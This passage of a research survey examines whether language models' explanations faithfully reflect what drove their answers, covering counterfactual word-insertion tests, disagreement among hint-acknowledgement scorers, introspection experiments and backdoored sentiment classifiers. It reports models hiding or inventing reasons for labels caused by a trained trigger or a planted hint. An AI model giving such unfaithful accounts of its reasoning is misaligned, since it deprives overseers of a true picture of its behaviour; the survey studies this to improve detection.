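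Explanations sometimes mention a word that had little effect on the model's probabilities. In one example, the premise was about a child holding up a white dress and the hypothesis was that a dog eats his food. Inserting "badly" into the hypothesis barely changed the probabilities, but the word still appeared in the new explanation, which was that a dog eating badly had nothing to do with the child.

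They also object to counting only changes of label. An edit that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not. They instead measure an edit's effect with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities:

I = ½ × Σ | p(label after the edit) − p(label before the edit) |.

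For instance, one premise was that four horses were pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis was that the horses were scrawny. When the researchers changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", the probability of neutral fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, contradiction rose from 23.6% to 94.4% and entailment stayed at 0.1%. The effect was therefore ½ × (0.701 + 0.708 + 0), or about 0.70. The model's explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word.

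Their correlational counterfactual test then relates the effects to the mentions. Let M be 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. With Ī and M̄ for the averages over all edits, the score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √( Σ (I − Ī)² × Σ (M − M̄)² ).

Here is an invented example with four edits. The average effect is 0.4 and the average mention is 0.5.

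| Effect I | Mention M | I − 0.4 | M − 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.20. The squared differences add up to 0.40 for the effects and 1.00 for the mentions, so r = 0.20 / √0.40, or about 0.32. If the explanations had mentioned only the two most influential words, r would have been 0.95. If they had mentioned all four, M would not vary and r would be undefined. A model that mentions words without regard to their effect will score close to zero on a large sample.

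### Results for Llama 2

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, prompting each with 20 examples of the task that included a label and a human explanation. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, had a chat version of Llama 2 judge how natural the edited sentences were, and kept the most natural fifth. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has the same kind of questions but longer explanations. The table shows the correlations, first with the label written before the explanation and then with the explanation written first, as in CoT.

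| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 / 0.141 | 0.047 / 0.065 | 0.040 / 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.227 / 0.189 | 0.055 / 0.036 | 0.036 / 0.201 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.411 / 0.304 | 0.083 / 0.038 | 0.172 / 0.238 |

ECQA shows why the objection matters. Its explanations scored as the most faithful among the three datasets on the counterfactual test, omitting the inserted word in only 24% to 32% of the cases where the label changed. But the correlations are close to zero, because ECQA explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question and so contain most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

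On e-SNLI, explanations written before the label had lower correlations than those written after it, at all three model sizes. Explaining first also lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. But on ComVE, the correlations were higher when the explanation came first. So writing the explanation before the label doesn't reliably make it a better guide to which words mattered.

### A simpler score and many more models

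Total variation distance requires the probability of every label, which companies don't always provide for their models. Siegel and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the effect I with 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. They call this version the phi-CCT, after the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It gave nearly the same results as the original CCT, accounting for 92% of the variance in the original's scores across their experiments, while the counterfactual test accounted for only 9%.

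Phi and r can differ when there are only a few examples. If the first two invented edits changed the label and the last two didn't, phi would be zero because the explanations mentioned one word from each pair, although r was 0.32.

Both correlations also depend on how often the insertions change the label. With TPR for the share of influential words that the explanations mention, FPR for the share of other words that they mention, and k for the ratio of influential to other insertions,

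phi = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[ (k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR) ].

Suppose a model mentions 60% of the inserted words that change its label and 10% of those that don't. If half of the insertions change the label, phi is 0.52. If only 2% do, the same mention rates give a phi of 0.22, because most of the words mentioned had no effect. Rates this low occur in practice, as on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the label that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave. When influential words are this rare, short explanations tend to get higher correlations because they mention fewer words of any kind.

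To reduce this problem, the researchers asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations of five different lengths and recorded TPR and FPR for each. They then calculated the F-AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words mattered and 1 if they identify those words perfectly.

They ran 75 models on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each model family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and all the faithfulness measures rose with task accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend with a different test, in which models edit an input to change their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often.

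The trend may not continue for the strongest models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which scores explanations by how well they help predict a model's behaviour, found steady improvement with size across six Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. Newer small models don't necessarily do well either. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, measured phi for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. Before any special training, the scores were close to zero, even though half the insertions changed the model's answer.

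#### What these scores say about shortcuts

A high correlation doesn't show that a model's explanations would mention a shortcut, because many of the inserted words are good reasons for the new label. For example, a premise that a bald person stands in front of a brick wall entails that a person is in front of a brick wall. One of the Llama 2 tests changed the hypothesis to "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall". The model's label switched from entailment to neutral, and its explanation was that the premise doesn't imply a takeout person. The inserted word justified the new label, so any competent explanation would mention it.

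The "greyish building" from the first section is different because the colour of a building has no bearing on whether a man is outdoors. A model that always mentions words like "takeout" and never mentions words like "greyish" could still score high if most of the influential insertions were like "takeout". None of these studies reports the two kinds of insertion separately.

Siegel and colleagues raise a related doubt. If a task has one natural method, a capable model will probably use it, and an explanation that imitates a person's reasoning will then be accurate by coincidence. They suggest testing models on tasks where people would not approve of the most accurate method, such as using a feature that the model has been told to ignore. Relying on an annotation artifact would be another example.

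Inserting one word at a time also misses redundant cues. If "nobody" and another word in the hypothesis are each enough to make a model answer contradiction, adding either one to a sentence that already contains the other will hardly change the probabilities. The test will then label the added word unimportant even though the model uses it.

### What counts as a mention

All of these scores depend on a program that checks whether an explanation mentions a word. Siegel and colleagues count a mention if the word appears anywhere in the explanation, even inside another word, or if some word in the explanation has the same stem. This works well enough for an unusual adverb such as "exultantly" but badly for "nobody", as the following invented explanations show. The hypothesis is always "Nobody was in the hall". The premise is "The hall was empty" in the first four and "The hall was full of dancers"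 in the last.

| What the model writes | Contains "nobody"? | Cites the word as a reason for the label? |
|---|---|---|
| "If the hall was empty, then nobody was in it. Entailment." | Yes | No |
| "The hypothesis says that nobody was in the hall. That is a different claim from the premise. Contradiction." | Yes | No |
| "The hypothesis has a negative subject, which usually means a conflict. Contradiction." | No | Yes |
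| "The word 'nobody' is irrelevant here. The sentences describe different situations. Contradiction." | Yes | No |
| "The hypothesis says nobody was there, but the dancers were. Contradiction." | Yes | Yes, but as part of a sound argument |

#### Repetition and paraphrase

The first two explanations repeat the word because they restate the hypothesis. A program that searches for the word would record a mention in both, so it would overstate how often the model cites the word as a reason. The correlational tests only partly correct for this, because they show whether repetition correlates with influence but not whether a particular sentence gives the word as a reason. Cheah and colleagues also checked for copying by measuring how many of an explanation's words came from the prompt. Ordinary NLI reasoning would also score high on this measure, because it has to refer to both sentences.

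The third explanation, by contrast, identifies the cue without using the word "nobody", so a text search would miss it. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations looking for such paraphrases and found none. But their small models wrote short explanations modelled on those of annotators, and a current model may well write "the negative wording" instead of quoting a word. Cheah and colleagues used a program that accepts different forms of the same word but not synonyms, and they warn that it may undercount mentions.

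A longer list of search terms would catch more paraphrases but also produce more false matches. For example, a search for "no" that accepts parts of words would also match "know", "another" and "nobody".

#### Dismissing the cue

The fourth explanation names the cue only to deny that it matters. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their program would count this as a mention. If rewording the hypothesis as "The hall was unoccupied" leaves the model's answer unchanged, the denial is true. If the answer changes to entailment, the denial is false and misleads a reader more than silence would, yet the model would still get credit for mentioning the cue.

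A dismissal can also be partly true. A model might write that "nobody" often signals contradiction but agrees with the premise here, and then answer entailment. This explanation discloses the association, but the claim that the model set it aside may be false. Checking that claim requires testing whether the word still lowers the probability of entailment.

#### Language models as judges

A language model can read an explanation in context, so it might be able to tell whether the explanation cites a word or only repeats or dismisses it. Siegel and colleagues tried using one this way but found that it wasn't straightforward and might introduce other errors. More recent evidence supports their caution, though it comes from multiple-choice questions rather than NLI.

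*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three scorers on the same 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open reasoning models. In every case, the prompt contained a hint towards a wrong answer and the model switched to that answer. The scorers classified each trace by whether it acknowledged the hint.

| Scorer | Traces counted as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
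| The patterns, then three language models for the traces that matched none | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The first figure is uncertain because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the text patterns. The other two figures agree with the breakdown. The combined system and Claude Sonnet 4 differ most on hints that present someone's opinion, where the combined system found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 53.9%. In 883 of these traces, only the combined system found an acknowledgement, and in two, only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

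A typical disputed trace includes the fact that a professor suggested answer B, followed by an analysis and a statement that it also leads to B. The patterns count this as a mention because they match "professor suggested". Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason. This stricter reading fits the definition of a mention used here. But neither scorer can determine whether the analysis was independent of the hint. It probably wasn't, since the model changed its answer to B after being given the hint.

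The combined system comes from *Lie to Me*, which told its three judges to look for a hint that was "load-bearing" and not merely mentioned. But the judges received only the traces that matched no pattern, so a passing reference that did match one still counted as an acknowledgement.

The choice of scorer also changes how models rank. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined system and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the combined system and third under Sonnet. Young recommends using at least two scorers and reporting the range, which shows how much the result depends on the scorer. The study had no human labels to compare the scorers with, so it can't establish which one is right.

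In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did collect human labels for 100 explanations in a similar experiment with hints. They used the language model gpt-oss-20b as a judge because a text search would also count hints that an explanation only repeats or rejects. A later section covers their main argument, that leaving out a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful.

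The judge agreed with the human labels 80% of the time. The error rates imply that people found a genuine mention in only 16 of the 100 explanations, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with them 84% of the time. This judge found five of the 16 mentions and wrongly reported a mention in nine other explanations. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 87% of the time and made only one false report, but it found just four of the 16 mentions. It would therefore have put the rate of mentions at 5%, compared with 14% for the first judge and 16% for the human labels.

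When mentions are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge. The measures that matter are how many genuine mentions it finds and how many it reports that aren't there. Studies of hiring and loan decisions, covered in a later section, set a threshold for how often a factor may come up in the reasoning, so they need not classify every case.

#### Words that a sound argument needs

The last explanation in the table is hard to score, even for a careful human reader. It rightly cites "nobody" as a reason, since the contradiction depends on that word, but a model that relies only on negative words could produce the same explanation.

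The correlational test wouldn't distinguish such a model from one that compares the sentences. Replacing "nobody" with "somebody" changes the correct label, so the edit has a large effect on both models, and both models' explanations mention the word. The model that relies on the shortcut would therefore score high even though its explanation doesn't disclose the shortcut.

Bias-conflicting examples help because no sound argument supports the label that the shortcut predicts. If the premise is "The hall was empty" and the hypothesis is that nobody was there, a model that answers "contradiction" and cites the negation can't be comparing the two correctly. The citation could still reflect a misreading, as in "The hypothesis says that nobody was there, which conflicts with an empty hall", which mistakes the meaning of the negative word. An explanation clearly discloses the shortcut only if it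 treats the word as evidence regardless of the premise, for example by saying that negative words usually signal a conflict.

Explanations of contradictions also contain their own negations. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) note in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that "A is not a B" is a typical form for explaining contradictions, while "A is a B" is typical for entailment. In their preliminary experiments, giving the explanation generator a different label could change the form of the explanation. A program that searches for "not" to check whether a model mentions a negation cue will therefore find the word in many explanations of contradictions, including those for hypotheses that contain no negation.

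### Testing the stated reasons

Some tests avoid having to detect mentions by checking whether the model's behaviour agrees with its explanation. Atanasova and colleagues built new inputs out of explanations. In one example, a model had labelled a pair neutral because people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the same model answered entailment, which contradicted its explanation. The researchers found such conflicts for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI examples. They could build new inputs for only 39% to 45%, because many explanations didn't contain suitable sentences.

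Sia and colleagues change only the hypothesis. Suppose a model labels a hypothesis about a dog as contradicting the premise, with the explanation that a dog is not a cat. They replace "dog" with "cat" in the hypothesis, and the label should change to entailment. If the model still predicts contradiction, its explanation is inconsistent with its behaviour.

This approach catches false reasons, but it can miss a shortcut when the stated reason is true. Suppose a model labels the pair about the dancers a contradiction and explains that dancers are not "nobody". The new hypothesis would be "Dancers were in the hall", and the expected label is entailment. A model that compares the sentences will give that label, and a model that relies on "nobody" probably will too, because the replacement has removed the cue.

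Different tests can also give different results for the same explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness measures to choose explanations for prompts on six benchmarks, including e-SNLI. The measures' results could differ substantially, which affected the choice of explanations and how much they helped.

### The missing test on annotation artifacts

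No published study appears to have measured the most direct version of the question, which is whether CoT on an NLI example cites a known annotation artifact when the artifact has influenced the label. Several studies come close, but each lacks a necessary part.

| Study | Task and cue | Tests reliance on the cue? | Scores mentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | NLI and common sense, random inserted words | Yes | Yes |
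| Yuan and colleagues | NLI, known cues such as negation and word overlap | Partly, through accuracy | No |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | NLI, known artifacts | Yes | No, because the models write no reasoning |
| Young | Multiple-choice questions, hints in the prompt | Yes | Yes |

The tests with inserted words can't simply be repeated with artifacts. Ravuru and Srivastava report that one of their overlap cues, more than two words in common, is present in 88.5% of MultiNLI's training examples. This cue has no single word to insert or to look for in the explanation. A model that disclosed it would have to write something like "the sentences share many words", which a program can't easily tell apart from a legitimate comparison of the sentences.

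A direct test for "nobody" would be easier to build. Researchers could run the CoT rewording test from the previous section on many bias-conflicting pairs like the one about the empty hall. They could then check how often the reasoning cites negative wording as evidence for contradiction, and whether it does so more often when "nobody" has a larger effect.

The main obstacle is that the effect may be small. In the invented figures from the previous section, a model using CoT answers contradiction 4% of the time with "nobody" and 3% without it. Out of 1,000 answers with the word, 40 would be contradictions, about ten of them caused by the word, with nothing to show which ten. Even if the model mentioned the cue in exactly those ten, only a quarter of the wrong answers would mention it. A judge that wrongly reported a mention in 11% of explanations that had none, as gpt-oss-20b did, would add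 more than 100 false mentions.

The test would be more practical for models that rely heavily on the cue. In the same invented example, the word raised the probability of contradiction from 0.17 to 0.62 when the model answered directly, so it would account for about 450 of the 620 contradictions in 1,000 answers. If the model explained those answers afterwards, honest explanations would mention the word often enough for even an imperfect scorer to detect it. This would test only post-hoc explanations, so CoT would need a separate test.

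## What models say about cues and rules learned in training

Several studies have fine-tuned models on a known cue or rule and then asked the models to explain their behavior. This training can give the cue a large effect on the label, which makes it easier to tell whether explanations mention the cue often enough. Because the researchers chose the rule, they can also compare each explanation with what the model learned.

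### Explaining a label that a trigger caused

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2 and tweets from Twitter Emotion. They added a trigger to a small part of the training data and changed the labels of those examples to a fixed target label. The trigger was the word "random" or a fixed sentence at the end of the text or, for SST-2 only, a particular sentence structure. The SST-2 models labelled 90% to 97% of ordinary reviews correctly, but gave the target label to 95% to 97% of reviews with a trigger.

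To get explanations, the researchers put the label in the prompt themselves. They gave the model a review followed by "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because" (or "negative because") and had it finish the sentence. They sampled five explanations for each of 100 ordinary and 100 triggered inputs.

In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation named the trigger word as the reason for the label. One of the reviews reads "The movie is unflinchingly bleak and desperate." Without a trigger, the model labelled it negative, and its explanations pointed to "bleak" and "desperate". With the trigger "##", the label became positive, and the explanations took different forms:

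- One cited the trigger, claiming that "##" has "a neutral or positive connotation".
- One reinterpreted the review. It conceded that "bleak" and "desperate" have negative connotations but found the movie "impactful and thought-provoking" overall.
- One seized on an irrelevant word, arguing that the review starts with "unflinchingly" and that this is positive. The review doesn't even start with that word.

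The reinterpretation is the most misleading of these because critics do praise bleak films, so a reader might accept it. The explanation that cites "##" counts as a mention, but it is wrong about how the cue works. The symbol has no connotation, and the model answers "positive" only because its training linked the symbol to that label. Other explanations include similar invented meanings for "random", such as "a fun word" or a sign of creativity. According to one, a reviewer who had called a film "god awful" used words like "random" to suggest enjoyment. A reader could learn from these explanations which word to investigate, but not the actual rule that a review ending in "random" is labelled positive regardless of its other content.

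The prompt's wording may have made that rule hard to state. The unfinished sentence is about the review's sentiment, not the model's decision, so it is most naturally completed with something in the review that sounds positive. The label was also fixed before the explanation began, so these explanations are post hoc and the 17% is not an estimate for CoT.

### Signs of an invented reason

The explanations for triggered inputs were worse. GPT-4o rated them on a scale of 1 to 5, and for SST-2 with the word trigger the average overall score was 1.96, compared with 4.09 for ordinary reviews. Two human raters' scores differed even more (1.49 against 4.84, and 1.57 against 4.45). The five explanations for one input were also less similar when the input contained a trigger.

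Adding the trigger word lowered the score only from 3.82 to 3.30 for a normal model without the trigger training, so the word alone doesn't explain the trained model's low scores. But the normal model was presumably explaining correct labels, while the trained model had to justify "positive" for a negative review. A fairer comparison would give the normal model an unaltered negative review followed by "is positive because". If its explanations were just as bad, the low scores would be due to the wrong label rather than the trigger.

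Ge and colleagues also gave GPT-4o five examples and had it guess which explanations came from triggered inputs. It was right 97.5% of the time, but it may have used a shortcut. The examples included the review as well as the explanation, and the word "random" followed the review in every triggered example and in none of the others. GPT-4o still scored 96.5% on reviews with the sentence trigger, which doesn't contain that word, so it probably used other evidence too, such as a label that obviously didn't fit the review.

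Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, developed a check that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It asks a classifier for a label and a short rationale, and then measures how loosely the rationale is connected to the input:

D = 1 − max(W, C).

W is the share of the rationale's content words that also occur in the input, and C is the rationale's highest similarity to any single clause of the input. If D is unusually high compared with ordinary inputs that received the same label, a person reviews the case. On two 7-billion-parameter models and five datasets, D separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones better than every method Liu and Zou compared it with. It was less reliable when the training had also shaped the explanations. The score doesn't measure disclosure, since a rationale that cites "random" looks well connected to an input that contains the word.

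#### Inside the model

Ge and colleagues also examined when the label forms inside the model. They used a method called the tuned lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. For ordinary reviews, a label became probable well before the end, but for triggered reviews this happened only in the last few layers. They summarised the difference with a measure called mean emergence depth:

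MED = (1/n) × Σ i × P(i),

where i is the number of the layer, P(i) is the highest probability that any word has at that layer, and the sum covers the last n = 10 layers. Despite the name, a higher value can mean that the label emerges earlier. Take an invented model with 32 layers. If P is 0.9 in all of the last ten layers, MED is 24.8. If P is 0.9 in only the last three and close to zero before that, MED is 8.4.

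MED was significantly lower for triggered reviews, but it also falls when the model is less certain throughout. For example, it would be 16.5 if P were 0.6 in all ten layers. The final probabilities were lower for triggered reviews, so the measure mixes lateness with uncertainty. MED also concerns only the label, because the researchers stopped the prompt just before the label would appear.

A separate measurement concerns the explanation itself. Attention weights indicate how much a language model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. The researchers calculated the share of attention that went to the input:

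share = attention to input / (attention to input + attention to the explanation so far).

This share was lower for triggered inputs, so the model relied less on the review and more on what it had already written. We would expect this if the reason were invented, because a negative review offers little support for the label "positive". Here too, the wrong label might produce the same pattern without a trigger, and attention is only a rough guide to what influences the output.

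### Asking for the rule

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) asked models to state the general rule behind their labels. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains 29 kinds of rule for labelling short strings of words as true or false. A string might be true if it starts with "lizard", if it contains both "ox" and "frog", or if it doesn't contain "pig". They gave the models labelled examples, told them that the pattern was very simple and could be put in plain English, and then asked for either the label of a new string or the rule.

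Correct labels on ordinary strings don't show which rule a model follows. If "dog" appears only in lower case, for example, the labels don't show whether the model's rule also covers "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested the models on strings unlike those they had seen, altered in 15 ways, including capital letters, misspellings, synonyms and translations (such as "gato" for "cat"). A model that still labels these strings as the rule requires is probably following that rule or something very close to it.

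The table shows percent accuracy for GPT-4 and four older OpenAI models, none of them fine-tuned for the task. Each figure is an average over the three rules that the model applied best to ordinary strings.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
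| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-3 applied its rules almost as accurately as GPT-4 but could rarely state them, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two descriptions. GPT-4's 72% comes from three of its best rules, so it might do worse on the other 26.

#### After fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 ordinary problems and 500 altered ones. For ten of the rules, it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. But when they asked it to state the rule, it was wrong in all 200 cases. The prompt still contained 32 labelled examples, though a person could work out every rule in the dataset from 16. GPT-3 had stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time on its best rules before fine-tuning, so the drop was small.

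Training on correct explanations of other rules helped little. For seven of the ten rules, accuracy stayed at 0%, and the best result was 40%. The model often named the right word but stated the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was that the input does not contain "suffix", the model answered that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". A program that searches explanations for the cue word would count this answer as a mention, although the stated rule would give nearly the opposite labels.

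#### Why failure is more informative

Sherburn and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. When GPT-4 states the correct rule, it may have inferred the rule from the labelled examples in the prompt. A person could infer it from the same examples without seeing GPT-4's answers, so a correct statement doesn't show that GPT-4 has any information about how it assigns labels.

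A model's failure to describe the rule it follows is harder to explain away. If its labels follow a simple rule even on altered strings, but it describes a different rule, its description of its own behaviour is wrong, whatever the cause.

The cause remains uncertain. The fine-tuned model may have learned something slightly different from the intended rule. To check this, the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and tested the model on it. Accuracy exceeded 90% on all ten rules for one alteration, but on only six when they inserted spaces into words and three when they added formatting marks. The grading was also strict, so for a rule that required "bat" at least three times, an answer that only required the word to be repeated counted as wrong.

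Sherburn and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Fine-tuning may have added little more than a last step that converts the model's final internal state into a label. The model would then be unable to describe that step.

### Models that can report what they learned

Other fine-tuned models have done much better. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple mathematical functions with meaningless names such as "rkadzu", but never on their definitions. When the researchers asked what a function computed, with no examples in the prompt, the model could often write the definition, such as dividing by three and rounding down, but it failed on some functions.

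This shows that the 0% for GPT-3 is not a general limit on fine-tuned models. But the comparison model was newer and had far more training data (about 5,000 relevant examples per function). The functions also had names, so the question could refer directly to what the model had learned.

#### Reporting preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how much weight they give to different factors. They assigned preferences to 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos. Each option has five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

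score = Σ weight × attribute value,

with the values rescaled so that different attributes are comparable. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without ever showing the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate each model's actual weights. The estimates correlated strongly with the assigned weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

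These reports were far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. But the models couldn't have relied on common sense, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, which were not in the prompt. When the original models answered the same questions, their answers had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01).

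Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined their own decision process. Training on the choices might also have taught the models, as a side effect, to state preferences that match those choices.

#### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same design on open models and measured the models' reports as training went on. The table shows two correlations for Qwen3-32B.

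| Training steps | Choices and assigned weights | Choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had already learned most of the preferences but couldn't report them accurately. Its reports became accurate later, although the training included no examples of such reports. Five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to make the right choices, but only the largest showed signs of accurate reporting. The reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

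The delay did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 family, where reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. Again, only the larger of the two models gave accurate reports. Qwen3-32B's reports also avoided the early slump when reasoning was turned on, though this result comes from a single training run.

How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of fine-tuning from one layer after another and found that the accurate version of Qwen3-32B stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They suspect that the information has to be available early enough for the later layers to put it into words.

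This explanation would fit the fine-tuned GPT-3 if its rule was stored in a last step before the label. It might also fit the triggered reviews, whose labels emerged late. But these studies used different models and measures, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Atkinson and colleagues also checked whether the models' reports and choices came from the same internal source. They compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how similar the parts of the network important for reporting were to those important for choosing. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports were not merely a separate habit picked up in training. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't determine whether an individual model's reports and choices share a source.

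#### When training makes reports worse

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the model was trained to imitate recipes that left out five common ingredients, including butter and garlic, and another was rewarded for omitting them. Both methods raised the share of dishes for which the model avoided all five from 4% to about 90%. When asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but that it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before this training, 0.16 after imitation and 0.07 after training with rewards.

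The rule may have kept the models from disclosing it, because a model can't report that it avoids butter without writing "butter", and both kinds of training discouraged that word. The trained models often left the five ingredients out even when describing someone else's cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model named at least one of them for 93% of dishes, but the trained models did so for only 36% and 14%.

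Agarwal concludes that the model fails only when asked to list the rule, because its answers about which ingredients it would use in a given dish predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because the model left out garlic only 19% of the time in this test, which doesn't fit a model that has learned to avoid it. Naming the ingredients for one dish is also closer to carrying out the task than to describing a rule.

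#### Broad tendencies and specific triggers

Models can also report their broader tendencies. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced this kind of self-report with a single rank-one adapter, a very small addition to the model's weights.

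A model can call itself harmful without identifying the words in a prompt that cause the harmful behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) treats identifying these words as a separate ability, called backdoor self-awareness. To show it, a model must name its trigger in response to a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger.

### A general rule and a single decision

These studies asked for different things, and some of their questions gave away much more of the answer than others.

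| Study | What the prompt provided | What the model had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | A triggered review and its label | A reason for the sentiment | Trigger named in about 17% of cases |
| Sherburn and colleagues, GPT-4 | Labelled examples | The rule | 72% correct |
| Sherburn and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-3 | Labelled examples | The rule | 0% correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The function's name | Its definition | Often correct, but unreliable |
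| Plunkett and colleagues | Two options and their five attributes | A weight for each attribute | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Agarwal | The name of a dish | Ingredients it would avoid | 0.07 to 0.16 of five named |

In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the prompt listed every factor that mattered, and the model only had to give a number for each. The equivalent question for an NLI model would be how heavily it weights negative words in the hypothesis, which someone can ask only if they already suspect that cue. A model might answer that question accurately and still never mention negative words when it explains why a particular pair is a contradiction.

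Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of CoT usually test whether models spontaneously mention the factors that influenced them, whereas their own study tests whether models can report such factors when asked. A model may leave out a cue because it is unable to report it, but it may also leave out one that it could report if asked.

Even a perfectly accurate general report may not explain a single decision. In the preference experiments, an attribute's contribution to a choice between options A and B is

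weight × (value for A − value for B).

Suppose Macbeth has these weights for three attributes of a condo (an invented example).

| Attribute | Weight | Value for A − value for B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | −0.5 | 20 |
| Floor area | 20 | −0.6 | −12 |

The contributions total 16, so Macbeth chooses A. Natural light has the largest weight, but ceiling height determined this choice, since without it the total would be −4 and he would choose B. A model that correctly reported all three weights could still give a false explanation by saying it chose A because of the light. Likewise, an NLI model might correctly report that it gives some weight to negative words without showing whether "nobody" determined the label of a particular pair.

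Conversely, the explanation that "random" is a fun word mentions the cue behind one label but doesn't reveal that the word would make the model label almost any review positive. Researchers could test how the two kinds of report are related by fine-tuning a model on a known cue, asking it for its general rule, and separately having it reason about individual examples in which the cue changes the label. None of these studies made that comparison.

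## Unmentioned factors in decisions about résumés, loans and admissions

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers knew which cue to look for because they had put it there. But when a model answers yes or no to an ordinary résumé or loan application, any detail in the text might have influenced the answer, so researchers have to guess which details to test.

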